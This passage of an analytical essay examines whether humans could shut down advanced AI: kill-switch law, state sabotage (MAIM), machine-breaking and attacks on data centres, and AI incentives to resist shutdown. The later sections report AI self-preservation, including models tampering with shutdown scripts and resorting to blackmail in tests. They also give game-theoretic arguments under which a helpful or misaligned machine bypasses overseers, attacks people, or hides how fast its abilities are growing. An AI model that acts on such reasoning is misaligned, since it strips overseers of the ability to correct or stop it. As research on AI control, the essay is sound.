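Officials with the power to shut down dangerous machines could also use it against harmless ones. An official might threaten a company's main product to punish its owner for criticising the government, or to help a competitor. A wider definition of danger would make this easier. The last item on the list in Lieu's bill, an AI that pursues a goal nobody intended, could describe much ordinary software that doesn't work properly.

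Lieu's bill would require the secretary to act in proportion to the incident and report each order to Congress. California's plan also requires compelling evidence and lets a court suspend an order. These safeguards take time, and delay matters most when a machine is spreading. Kennedy's version avoids government abuse by leaving the switch with the company, but it has no remedy if the company refuses to use it.

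Attackers might use the switch as well. CSET's guide cites industrial emergency shutdown systems, which stop refineries and chemical plants when conditions become hazardous, as evidence that kill switches are a familiar technology. But in 2017 hackers broke into the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia with malware later named Triton. They apparently made a mistake, and the system shut the plant down. Had they succeeded, they could have disabled the system and left the plant running during an accident.

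A kill switch for AI would attract some attackers who want to trigger it and others who want to disable it. A criminal, or a foreign government in a crisis, could threaten to stop a system that hospitals rely on. Someone who wanted a dangerous machine to keep running could secretly break the switch and leave its indicator light on. The risk grows with the number of computers that can send the shutdown command, so a switch that officials can operate from anywhere within seconds is the most exposed.

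A shutdown switch that requires two people to turn keys on site is much harder to hack. It is also slower, and either person can refuse.

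## Sabotage by rival states and private groups

Every switch described so far belongs to the machine's operator or to a government with authority over the operator. If neither wants to shut the machine down, outsiders could still sabotage it. A foreign state might do so because it fears what a rival would gain from AI, and private groups because they fear for their jobs, neighbourhoods or lives.

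### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that any great power would try to stop a rival from building a superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, had once expected people simply to turn dangerous computers off.

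They reasoned that a rival's superintelligence threatens other states whether or not the rival can control it. A rival in control could use it to dominate everyone else, perhaps by finding a way round their nuclear weapons. If the rival lost control, the machine would be the threat. Other states therefore have a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, by secretly interfering with a model's training or physically attacking data centres.

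Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD). Each state knows that a bid for dominance through AI would provoke sabotage, so ideally none makes one and no sabotage takes place. Eliezer Yudkowsky had already written in 2023 that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", but he wanted to enforce an international ban on advanced AI. MAIM, at least in its simplest form, is supposed to work without any agreement between states.

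A threat of sabotage can deter a rival only if four conditions hold. The state making the threat must be able to see how far its rival has got, and both sides need some idea of how much progress would trigger sabotage. The sabotage must do lasting damage, and the rival must believe it will happen. Critics have disputed all four conditions, and *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to many of their objections.

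### Seeing a rival's progress

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states could follow each other's progress well enough. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may leave no outward sign. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent much less on its R1 model than American companies spend on their leading ones. When R1 appeared in January 2025, senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

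Arnold describes two possible mistakes. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, take this for a race to superintelligence, and attack. Or it might not notice a new kind of model until too late. Fear of the second mistake makes the first more likely, because a government that expects to be permanently dominated if it waits may act on weak evidence.

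Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That seems true, and it answers the charge that their policy creates the danger, but it doesn't address whether the policy would work. Their stronger point is that security at most AI laboratories is lax and that intelligence agencies already routinely spy on rivals' technology.

In 2026, OpenAI took more than two months to understand what its own agents were doing, even though it had full access to its records. A foreign agency would find it much easier to count chips than to judge how dangerous the model running on them is.

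### Where the line lies

Hendrycks's main example of a line is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs carry out AI research with no human involvement. He expects that a recursion would take months, long enough for other states to detect and disrupt it.

David Abecassis objects in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this is about as late as anyone could react. A state could also approach the line gradually. If AI does slightly more of a laboratory's research each month, no particular month justifies an attack. Drawing the line at dangerous abilities wouldn't help much, since a model that programs better is probably also better at AI research, whatever its makers intended. Abecassis also finds the plan circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat.

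Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear force to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not defined "sufficiently", and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. But the example works because everybody would recognise an attack that blacked out half of America as extreme. A laboratory that let AI do 70% of its research instead of 60% would probably not alarm anyone in the same way.

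Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Other states could monitor either more easily, but everyone would wait longer for some of the benefits of AI.

### Delaying a project or stopping it

Abecassis also doubts that sabotage can do more than slow a project. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could return to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides continued more slowly.

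Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, which advises the American government, adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja think present AI projects are more fragile than this. The data centres are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

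A harder objection comes from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*: a state that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as a state whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Let *G* be what a state gains if its project succeeds, *K* what it loses if sabotage stops the project, and *q* the chance that sabotage does stop it. Compared with not trying, racing is worthwhile if

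(1 − *q*) × *G* > *q* × *K*.

If the gain is 100 times the loss, sabotage has to succeed more than 99% of the time to deter the state. Threatening ten times as much damage, for example by also attacking other industries, would lower that threshold to about 91%, but it would also make a war more likely. A government that strongly dislikes risk might hold back even if sabotage were less likely to succeed, but one that expected its rival to race anyway would have even more reason to try.

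Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if a rival keeps racing, because the rival would have to spend money on protection and might choose less dangerous methods. A delay could also make suppression easier, since people could use the time to build and test kill switches. But delaying a project by six months only postpones the start of the period of dependence. It doesn't lengthen *T* unless the saboteurs also delay robots and chip factories.

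### Whether anyone would believe the threat

A state that threatens sabotage may be deterred from carrying it out. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that in 2018 the American government declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of such a strike. Most governments also regard training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this attitude to change as the stakes become clear, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

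In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Oscar Delaney later estimated the probability of each step in the argument, assuming for simplicity that the United States is ahead and China is the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%.

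The 25% is the chance that the first two steps happen and the United States also gives in. Delaney describes it as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months, but by his own definitions the first two steps are enough for that, and their combined probability is 42%. His estimates are personal judgements, but they are much more modest than the claim that no superpower would remain passive.

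He thinks China could make its threat believable by starting with cyberattacks and minor sabotage and leaving time to negotiate before going further. That is probably the best answer to people who think the threat is a bluff. But escalating gradually would take time, and Mazarr and his colleagues fear that a state which reached superintelligence first could block any further attack, so each side would have a reason to hurry.

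### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear retaliation likely enough to deter an attack, and doubt that MAIM shares them. The differences that matter most here are these:

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What provokes a response | A launch, which is unmistakable | Gradual progress with no obvious threshold |
| Warning | A state can see the missiles coming | A project may be hidden or hard to interpret |
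| Effect of the response | It almost certainly devastates the attacker | It may only delay the project |
| Risk from the technology itself | A weapon does nothing until somebody launches it | An AI may escape its owner's control |

Hendrycks and Khoja say they meant the comparison with MAD mainly as a teaching aid. MAD relies on retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on acting first, so it doesn't need weapons that survive a first strike, and a saboteur can deter others without being identified. They instead compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which fits better but is not very encouraging. Stuxnet damaged Iran's centrifuges around 2010, yet the United States was still bombing Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

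Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first. An American president who doubted a radar warning could wait, because submarines could still retaliate the next day. Under MAIM, a leader who waits may permanently lose the chance to act. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr therefore warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

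Mazarr thinks this danger is avoidable because superintelligence will probably arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields. If he is right, no single moment will give any country complete dominance, and governments will have less reason to attack.

### A rival's project and a runaway machine

MAIM could make up for one weakness in the argument about suppression, which is that a company earning billions from a machine may refuse to stop it, and its own government may agree. A foreign state gets none of the money and may be glad to see the machine destroyed. Hendrycks's line, an AI that could do all AI research, would also come at about the right time, since such an AI would probably be near-human or beyond.

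A state has as much reason to sabotage an obedient machine that makes its rival powerful as a disobedient one, and it has no plan to sabotage its own. Sabotage could therefore destroy a harmless machine abroad while a misaligned one at home keeps running.

The threat also encourages states to protect their machines. Mazarr proposes that the United States hide, disperse, harden and actively defend parts of its AI infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also want to make the AI industry more resilient, so that nobody expects to gain by attacking it. This might well make war less likely, but it would also make the machines harder to stop, because a model with backups in ten secret, guarded sites is well placed to survive its own operators' attempts to shut it down. In the terms used earlier, *s* would get longer, and secrecy would probably lengthen *r* for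 everyone outside the project.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang prefer to keep AI projects vulnerable to attack, and suggest building data centres far from cities so that sabotage would kill fewer people. One policy Delaney lists for people who favour MAIM is to stop short of the highest level of computer security, so that rivals can see what a project is doing. But spies who can watch a project can probably also steal the model, and every theft adds another operator who would have to agree to switch it off.

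### What the Luddites broke

Private groups were sabotaging machines long before states worried about AI. The best-known were the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in organised raids between 1811 and 1816.

The raids began around Nottingham, where knitters broke stocking frames. William Lee had invented the frame in 1589, and the knitters earned their living on it. They objected to employers who used frames to make cheap, poor-quality goods and who cut wages. In Yorkshire, skilled workers who trimmed woollen cloth by hand attacked the shearing frames that were replacing them. In Lancashire, crowds attacked mills with power looms and in April 1812 burned down one at Westhoughton, near Bolton.

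The state sided with the owners. Parliament outlawed the breaking of stocking frames in 1788 and made it punishable by death in March 1812. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties, and some mill owners shot at raiders. After trials at York in January 1813, the authorities hanged 17 men, three of them for murdering a mill owner. Later that year, Parliament replaced the death penalty for frame-breaking with transportation to a penal colony, but it restored the death penalty in 1817.

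The Luddites won a few local victories. Some Nottingham employers raised wages for a time, and some Yorkshire owners stopped using their shearing frames. But the raiders broke only about a thousand of the roughly 25,000 stocking frames in the Midlands, and other machines spread quickly. Yorkshire reportedly had about 100 shearing frames in 1806 and more than 1,400 in 1817. By the usual estimates, Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813, 14,000 in 1820 and 55,000 in 1829.

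Another wave of attacks gives a rough idea of how little direct damage can achieve against a growing industry. Over three days in April 1826, during a severe slump, crowds in Lancashire destroyed about a thousand power looms. If the number of looms grew steadily during the 1820s, Britain then had about 35,000 and was adding about 16% a year, so the crowds destroyed about 3% of them, or some ten weeks' growth. This estimate leaves out any manufacturers who were too frightened to buy looms, but there can't have been many, given how many looms there were three years later.

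Machine-breaking sometimes worked better. In 1830 farm labourers in southern England destroyed hundreds of threshing machines in the Swing riots, and the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that the machines did not return on the old scale. One likely reason is that labour was so cheap that many farmers gained little from the machines and did not much mind losing them. The owner of a profitable near-human machine would have more reason to replace it, like the Lancashire mill owners who bought more looms.

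### Attacks since 2025

Recent attacks on AI and related technology have been small and scattered. In June 2025 people set fire to several of Waymo's driverless taxis in Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. Waymo suspended service in part of the city and later resumed it. The cars seem to have been convenient targets in a protest about something else.

Semafor's *Data-center proponents targeted by shooter* (2026) connects burned Waymos and robots covered in graffiti with a wider backlash against AI. Its main story is a shooting in April 2026. A few days after an Indianapolis councillor spoke in favour of building data centres, somebody fired 13 shots at his home and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Nobody was hurt, and the police called the incident isolated.

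According to ABC Money's *The AI Backlash Is Turning Violent* (2026), a young man allegedly attacked Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and then threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Two days later, a man and a woman opened fire outside Altman's home.

Protesters have also attacked buildings. In July, the Dutch branch of the climate group Extinction Rebellion attacked the foundations of a data centre under construction in Amsterdam, which Microsoft will probably rent, according to Dutch newspapers. The developer denied any effect on the work and planned legal action, according to CNews' Russian news report *Стройплощадку дата-центра Microsoft закидали* (2026). The group promised to attack other sites. Wilkins' *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (2026) reports that in September protesters ransacked an AI laboratory and left graffiti calling on people to burn data centres.

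None of these attacks is known to have stopped an AI model from running. People attack targets they can reach, and a parked taxi or a councillor's front door is much easier to reach than the inside of a guarded data centre. A widely used model also runs in many buildings, so its developer could lose one and serve customers from the others.

### Slower projects or better guards

Lawful opposition seems to have done far more to slow construction. Over two years, communities blocked or delayed American data-centre projects worth about $64 billion, according to ABC Money. Some of these projects were only delayed, and a company that one town turns away can try another. But ABC Money also reports that voters in Festus, Missouri, removed four council members a week after the council approved a $6 billion data centre despite protests. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium, although the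 governor vetoed it.

Intimidation may still work on minor officials, who have no bodyguards. Gizchina's *Rising Tensions* (2026) reports that a township treasurer in Michigan resigned in tears at a public meeting after death threats over a planned data centre. It also claims that violence and threats led more than 500 local governments to adopt restrictions. That explanation is doubtful, since local governments have other reasons to restrict data centres, including noise and electricity demand.

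Violence can also make it harder for opponents to be heard. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes public meetings where police arrested residents. An official who has received death threats may well stop holding open meetings, and peaceful objectors would then lose their best chance to change the decision.

Semafor reports that companies are paying more for security and repairs. This makes AI slightly more expensive, but guards and fences also protect a machine from anyone who later has a better reason to attack it. Governments have also begun to treat data centres as essential. Britain classed them as critical national infrastructure in 2024, mainly because of outages and cyberattacks. A government that sees AI as a source of national power has at least as much reason to protect data centres as Parliament had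 to protect stocking frames.

Private sabotage would be more useful to the argument about suppression if the attackers chose their targets by how dangerous the machines were. Most seem to choose for other reasons, such as a building's effect on the neighbourhood or the climate. The Luddites knew which frames they wanted to break, but people who attack a data centre because it has pushed up their electricity bills will go to the one near their town. The most dangerous machine may be running a thousand miles away, in a rented hall that nobody has protested about.

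## How the threat of shutdown would change the machine's behaviour

A near-human machine could learn about kill switches, court orders and saboteurs as easily as people can, and it could plan around them. The fifth premise, No escape by foresight, is that such planning would not save it. How hard it would try to avoid shutdown depends on its goals, and researchers disagree about whether it would resist at all.

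### Why a machine might want to stay on

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep running. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) quotes his example of a robot built only to play chess. The robot can't win games while it is off, and Omohundro wrote that without special precautions it will resist attempts to turn it off and try to copy itself onto other machines.

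Stuart Russell makes the same point about a robot that fetches coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose the robot succeeds 99% of the time if people leave it alone, but there is a 5% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Its chance of success is then about 94%. Disabling the switch would raise that to 99%, so a robot whose only goal was to fetch the coffee would do it.

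*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) mentions the opposite view, that an AI has no reason to resist shutdown unless somebody programs it to preserve itself. Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, is the best-known defender of this view. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that animals want to survive because evolution selected the ones that did, and that machines have no such history. In a public exchange that year, LeCun also told Russell that designers could add safeguards to a machine's objective.

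The point about evolution doesn't answer Russell, whose robot has no survival instinct. The point about safeguards is stronger. Disabling the switch raises the coffee robot's chance of getting the coffee by only five percentage points, so it would leave the switch alone if it disliked disobedience even a twentieth as much as it liked coffee. But it is hard to give a machine that dislike. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, write that nobody yet knows how to set an agent's goals to avoid unwanted behaviour. They add that some people may build self-preserving machines on purpose.

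Clark describes a 2021 proof by Alexander Turner and others that, in environments with certain symmetries, most possible goals make it best to keep one's options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. But developers don't choose goals at random. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has argued that even if they did, we shouldn't conclude that the machine would probably choose to promote its own survival. Clark replies that his own argument doesn't depend on such odds, because an early shutdown makes any goal that takes time harder to achieve. He accepts that this shows the machine would have an incentive to avoid shutdown, but not that it would act on that incentive.

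### Tests on existing models

Several groups have tested whether AI models resist shutdown. In 2025 Palisade Research reported that some models tampered with a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems, in some runs despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. Anthropic placed models in a fictional company whose managers planned to replace them, and models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail.

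The dispute is mostly about what this behaviour means. Researchers at Google DeepMind examined Palisade's set-up and found that the interference stopped when the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority over the maths. They think the model had received two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one. Palisade later reported that clearer instructions reduced the behaviour but did not remove it in every model. Other critics think that models in such contrived scenarios may be imitating the many stories in which a machine fights to survive.

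In February 2025, before these tests appeared, Bengio and colleagues wrote that earlier experiments had shown self-preservation to be possible in AI agents. In August 2026, Clark still called it an open question whether the leading models treat shutdown as a bad outcome. The break-ins of that year don't settle the question, because although OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board after losing it, they apparently did so to continue their task.

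Russell gives his robot the same motive, wanting to finish a task, so that motive doesn't make the behaviour harmless. More reassuringly, a clear instruction usually worked, as LeCun would expect. But a model that obeyed in these tests left only a few maths problems unfinished, while a near-human machine shut down in the middle of a project lasting years would lose much more.

### The off-switch game

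Clark argues that a machine devoted to human welfare would have no reason to kill people, but might try to ensure that nobody used its off switch. Suppose it cared equally about 8 billion people, and 800 of them could order it to stop. Manipulating those 800 would directly affect only one person in ten million, so the harm to them would count for little against the good the machine expected to do. It could instead make itself indispensable, which would raise *C*, the cost of a shutdown, or it could obey. Clark expects it to choose whichever option requires the least sacrifice.

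His argument assumes that the machine sees no value in correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who include Russell, studied a robot that does. It wants whatever a particular human wants, but it isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action worth *U* to her, where *U* may be negative, and it has three choices:

- act at once, bypassing the switch, which is worth the average of *U*, written E[*U*];
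- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- propose the action and wait while she decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off.

If she always judges correctly, she allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Waiting is then worth E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never less than the value of acting or of switching off, because she always picks the better of the two. If the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better. The robot lets her switch it off because it expects her to do so only when acting would be a mistake.

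Suppose the machine's action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. Waiting for the human overseer's decision has an expected value of 6, because she allows the good action and blocks the bad one.

### Careless judges and prejudiced ones

People make mistakes, however. Suppose the human gives the wrong answer at a rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

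0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*.

This falls below 2, the value of acting at once, when *e* is above 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot should sometimes refuse to wait for a person with poor judgement. In their example, a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

Discrimination is a different kind of error, in which the human stops every bad action but also stops good ones at a rate *d* because she dislikes machines. Waiting for her decision is then worth 6(1 − *d*), so the robot does better to bypass her once *d* is above two thirds. The robot tolerates more prejudice than carelessness because a prejudiced human still stops every bad action.

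Those thresholds depend heavily on how confident the robot is. With the same stakes of +10 and −10, they fall as follows:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Error rate above which it bypasses a careless judge | Rate of wrongly blocked actions above which it bypasses a prejudiced judge |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 67% |
| 90% | 10% | 11% |
| 99% | 1% | 1% |

These numbers are only illustrations. A machine that is usually right, and knows it, has little reason to defer to a judge who blocks good actions even occasionally. If people are as prejudiced against robots as some psychologists expect, even a machine that wants to help them may therefore have a reason to evade their control.

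A designer could make the robot less confident than the evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes it more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. A follow-up, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), extends the result to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

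### When a helpful machine would not wait

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that even a small chance of human error can give a machine reason to act without asking. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth only 40.5, even if her answer is always right, because the hotel has just a 10% chance of being a mistake, and a small one. Rob therefore does better not to ask if her answer is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time.

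People mishear, lie and deceive themselves, so an error rate above 1.2% is easy to believe. That would hardly matter if the decision were about a hotel. But Neth also considers a machine confident in a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. The same reasoning could lead the machine to carry out that plan without asking.

Neth adds that a machine might not value the human's answer. The proof assumes that the machine maximises average value and is certain to revise its beliefs correctly. A cautious designer might instead build a machine that gives special weight to the worst outcomes, and it can prefer to avoid evidence that might mislead it. The game was also supposed to spare designers from describing human values exactly. But if the machine's willingness to wait depends on its initial beliefs about those values, designers have to get those beliefs right,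 which is presumably just as hard.

Even a human who never makes mistakes may not be worth waiting for if the machine knows something she doesn't. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an assistant has some code that should delete files from a person's computer. Only the person knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

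| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking, since that code never does much harm, and asks only about the newer code.

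If the assistant could tell the person everything it had seen, she could safely make every decision. But Garber and colleagues found that giving her more information, or allowing only a little communication, sometimes makes it best for the assistant to ask her less often.

An assistant that skips a question about old code is not seizing power, and it shouldn't ask about everything. But when it acts without permission, its operators may not be able to tell whether its reasons were good or bad. A near-human machine that reads far more documents than its operators would often know things they don't.

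Other researchers have tried different ways to design machines that accept shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the aim as an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, neither prevents nor causes the button press, and otherwise does its job well. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes agents with no preference between a longer run and a shorter one, so that they would not give anything up to change how long they run. Bengio and colleagues would rather build a system that explains the world and estimates probabilities without pursuing goals, and use it to check what riskier agents propose to do. If such designs work, they would strongly support the fifth premise, but only for machines whose makers adopt them.

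### Machines with goals of their own

The robot in the off-switch game has the same goals as the human. A misaligned machine may learn that people dislike its plan and still have no reason to drop it. Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, analyse this case in *AI Rights for Human Safety* as a game between people and AIs of roughly human ability.

Under present law, a company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it at will. Salib and Goldstein expect companies to do this often, because an AI that shares 40% of its owner's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80%. If the AI resisted, the authorities would take the company's side. The AI would therefore have a reason to disable both its owner and anyone else who might help to switch it off.

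In the game, each side can attack the other or ignore it. An attack by people includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. An attack by the AI includes anything that would permanently stop people from pursuing their own goals. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff and the second is the people's:

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
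| AI ignores people | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Against an attacker it gets 1,000 instead of nothing, and against a peaceful opponent it gets 5,000 instead of 3,000. So both attack and get 1,000 each, when peace would have given them 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Salib and Goldstein stress that the result depends on the order of the payoffs, not on their exact values.

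Each side would attack out of fear if it expected the other to attack, and out of greed if it expected the other to stay peaceful. The payoff of 5,000 for attacking a peaceful opponent looks too high for a machine that still depends on people, because it might lose its electricity and its supply of chips. If the payoff were only 2,000, the machine would leave peaceful people alone. But the people's payoffs have not changed, so they would still attack, and a machine that expected this would attack too, because it would still prefer 1,000 to nothing. Dependence keeps the machine peaceful only if it sees some chance that people will stay peaceful, or if fighting back would gain it nothing.

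Salib and Goldstein argue that legal penalties wouldn't deter such a machine, because it already expects the worst people can do to it. If so, general hostility won't keep machines in line. The threat of shutdown restrains a machine only if good behaviour makes shutdown less likely. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of escaping if it tries. If people leave half of all well-behaved machines running, it does better to behave well. If they shut down 95% of them, good behaviour gives it only a 5% chance of survival, so it does better to try to escape.

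Nine out of ten of those attempts would fail, and the failures would warn people about other machines. A hostile society might therefore get more warnings than a tolerant one. But a machine whose chances were improving would have a reason to wait, and waiting would make its attempt less likely to fail.

### Rights as a remedy

Salib and Goldstein doubt that a law against shutting down a machine without good reason would give it enough to lose. The owner could still make the machine work entirely for the owner's ends, so the law would give it little of what it wants.

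In their example, such a law moves 1,500 from people to the AI when people exploit it and it submits. The AI then gets 1,500 by obeying, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting. People get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. The result is peaceful but not very fair, and it breaks down easily. If a one-sided attack had been worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have had to give the AI more than 1,000 to keep it obedient, leaving themselves with less than 3,000. People also could not credibly promise to respect the right as AIs became more capable.

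Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. People might give an AI computing time in return for a cure for a cancer. A contract never to attack would be worthless, because a successful attack would leave nobody to enforce it. They rely on many small trades, which benefit both sides and would end if either destroyed the other. With the payoffs in the first table, peace would be worth more than a surprise attack if each side expected to gain more than 2,000 from future trade.

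The proposal is ingenious but has weaknesses. If trade changes only the payoffs for peace, mutual attack remains a stable outcome, because a side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by staying peaceful, so each side would still need a reason to trust the other. The game also treats humanity as one player, a simplification that Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. A company could lose a valuable asset if its AI gained the right to work for itself, and would probably fight the law. Rights in one country also would not reassure an AI that another country was about to delete.

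Trade also keeps the peace only while people have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could have something to sell for much longer than many expect. Even an AI that did every job better than people might leave some jobs to them to concentrate on more valuable work, just as a lawyer who types quickly may still employ a typist. This reasoning holds when neither side can take the other's property. But an AI that could seize people's land and power stations might gain more from those than from human labour.

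The biggest problem these rights pose for the argument about suppression is that they would end most of the discrimination that was supposed to keep machines poor. An AI with a bank account could buy solar farms and robots and hire lawyers, all of which would shorten *T* or lengthen *s*. Salib and Goldstein could reply that they are trying to make suppression unnecessary, and they don't claim that rights would remove every danger. But a society can't get the full benefit of both policies, because refusing to deal with machines keeps them weak but gives them little to gain from peace, while trading with them increases both what they gain from peace and their means to break it.

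### Bargaining while the balance shifts

People and machines might also bargain directly. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* summarises the political scientist James Fearon's theory of why bargaining between states fails. War is wasteful, so rational states should prefer a settlement that reflects their strength. They may still fight because each has private information about its strength and a reason to exaggerate it, or because one of them can't be trusted to keep the agreement. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies this kind of theory to AI with broadly human abilities.

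Suppose that people and a machine both want resources worth 100, that each side would lose 10 by fighting, and that the machine would have a 20% chance of winning. Fighting is worth 20 − 10 = 10 to the machine and 80 − 10 = 70 to people. Both would therefore prefer any deal that gives the machine between 10 and 30 to a fight.

If the machine wrongly believes it would win half the time, it will demand at least 40, while people will offer no more than 30. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely with AI because its abilities are hard to measure, people can't easily see how it works, and the two sides may interpret the same evidence differently.

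Suppose both sides agree that the machine has a 20% chance of winning a fight, but expect that chance to rise to 60% next year. The machine could then reject any deal that gave it less than 50, so people would keep at most 50. If they fight now, they can expect 70. The machine may promise to remain content with 20, but nobody could hold it to that promise next year. Goldstein expects that rapid jumps in AI's abilities will cause this problem. He also worries that the two sides may lack a focal point, an obvious place to draw a line, such as the river that sometimes divides two countries.

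The end of the machine's dependence on people would be a shift of this kind. A machine that needs people today but will not need them in five years can't prove that it will keep its promises afterwards. People who understand this have a reason to stop it early, even if it has behaved well so far, which supports the Will premise. But a machine that understands this too has a reason to make its progress look slower than it is.

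Goldstein suggests measuring AIs' abilities better, limiting how fast they improve, designing them to resemble people and letting them take part in democratic institutions. The first two measures would also help people who want to be able to suppress a machine, by giving them clearer warnings and probably more time. Political rights would make suppression harder, because a politician who needed AIs' votes would hesitate to order one shut down.

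### A machine whose plans people can read

A machine's foresight would be less useful to it if people could see what it was planning. Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, proves a theorem about an extreme version of this advantage. He calls an AI superhuman if it outperforms a representative person in at least one game, is never outperformed by that person in any game, and never plays worse than an average human player. He shows that no such AI can exist if three assumptions hold:

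- **Freedom of the Mind:** the AI can't copy the person's brain and so can't always predict what the person will do.
- **Access:** the person can read the AI's code and knows its strategy at every point in the game.
- **Rationality:** the person always chooses the best reply to that strategy.

The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue. Each time a player continues, the total prize grows, but whoever stops gets the larger share. The player with the last turn should stop, so the player before should stop first, and so on back to the first player, who should stop immediately. But in experiments with long versions of the game, most people continue for a while and earn more by doing so. An AI that nearly always stopped at once would therefore do worse than an average person. If it continued more often, a person who had read its code could plan the best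 moment to stop and earn more than it did.

Ismail's result is much weaker than the word "impossible" suggests. An AI could beat everyone at chess, finance and war and still fail to be superhuman in Ismail's sense because it lost a little money at the centipede game. The Access assumption fails for today's AI models, since people can have a model's files without knowing what it will do in every situation. Even if people knew its strategy, they might not be able to work out the best reply. Ismail accepts that the result no longer follows if any of the three assumptions is false.

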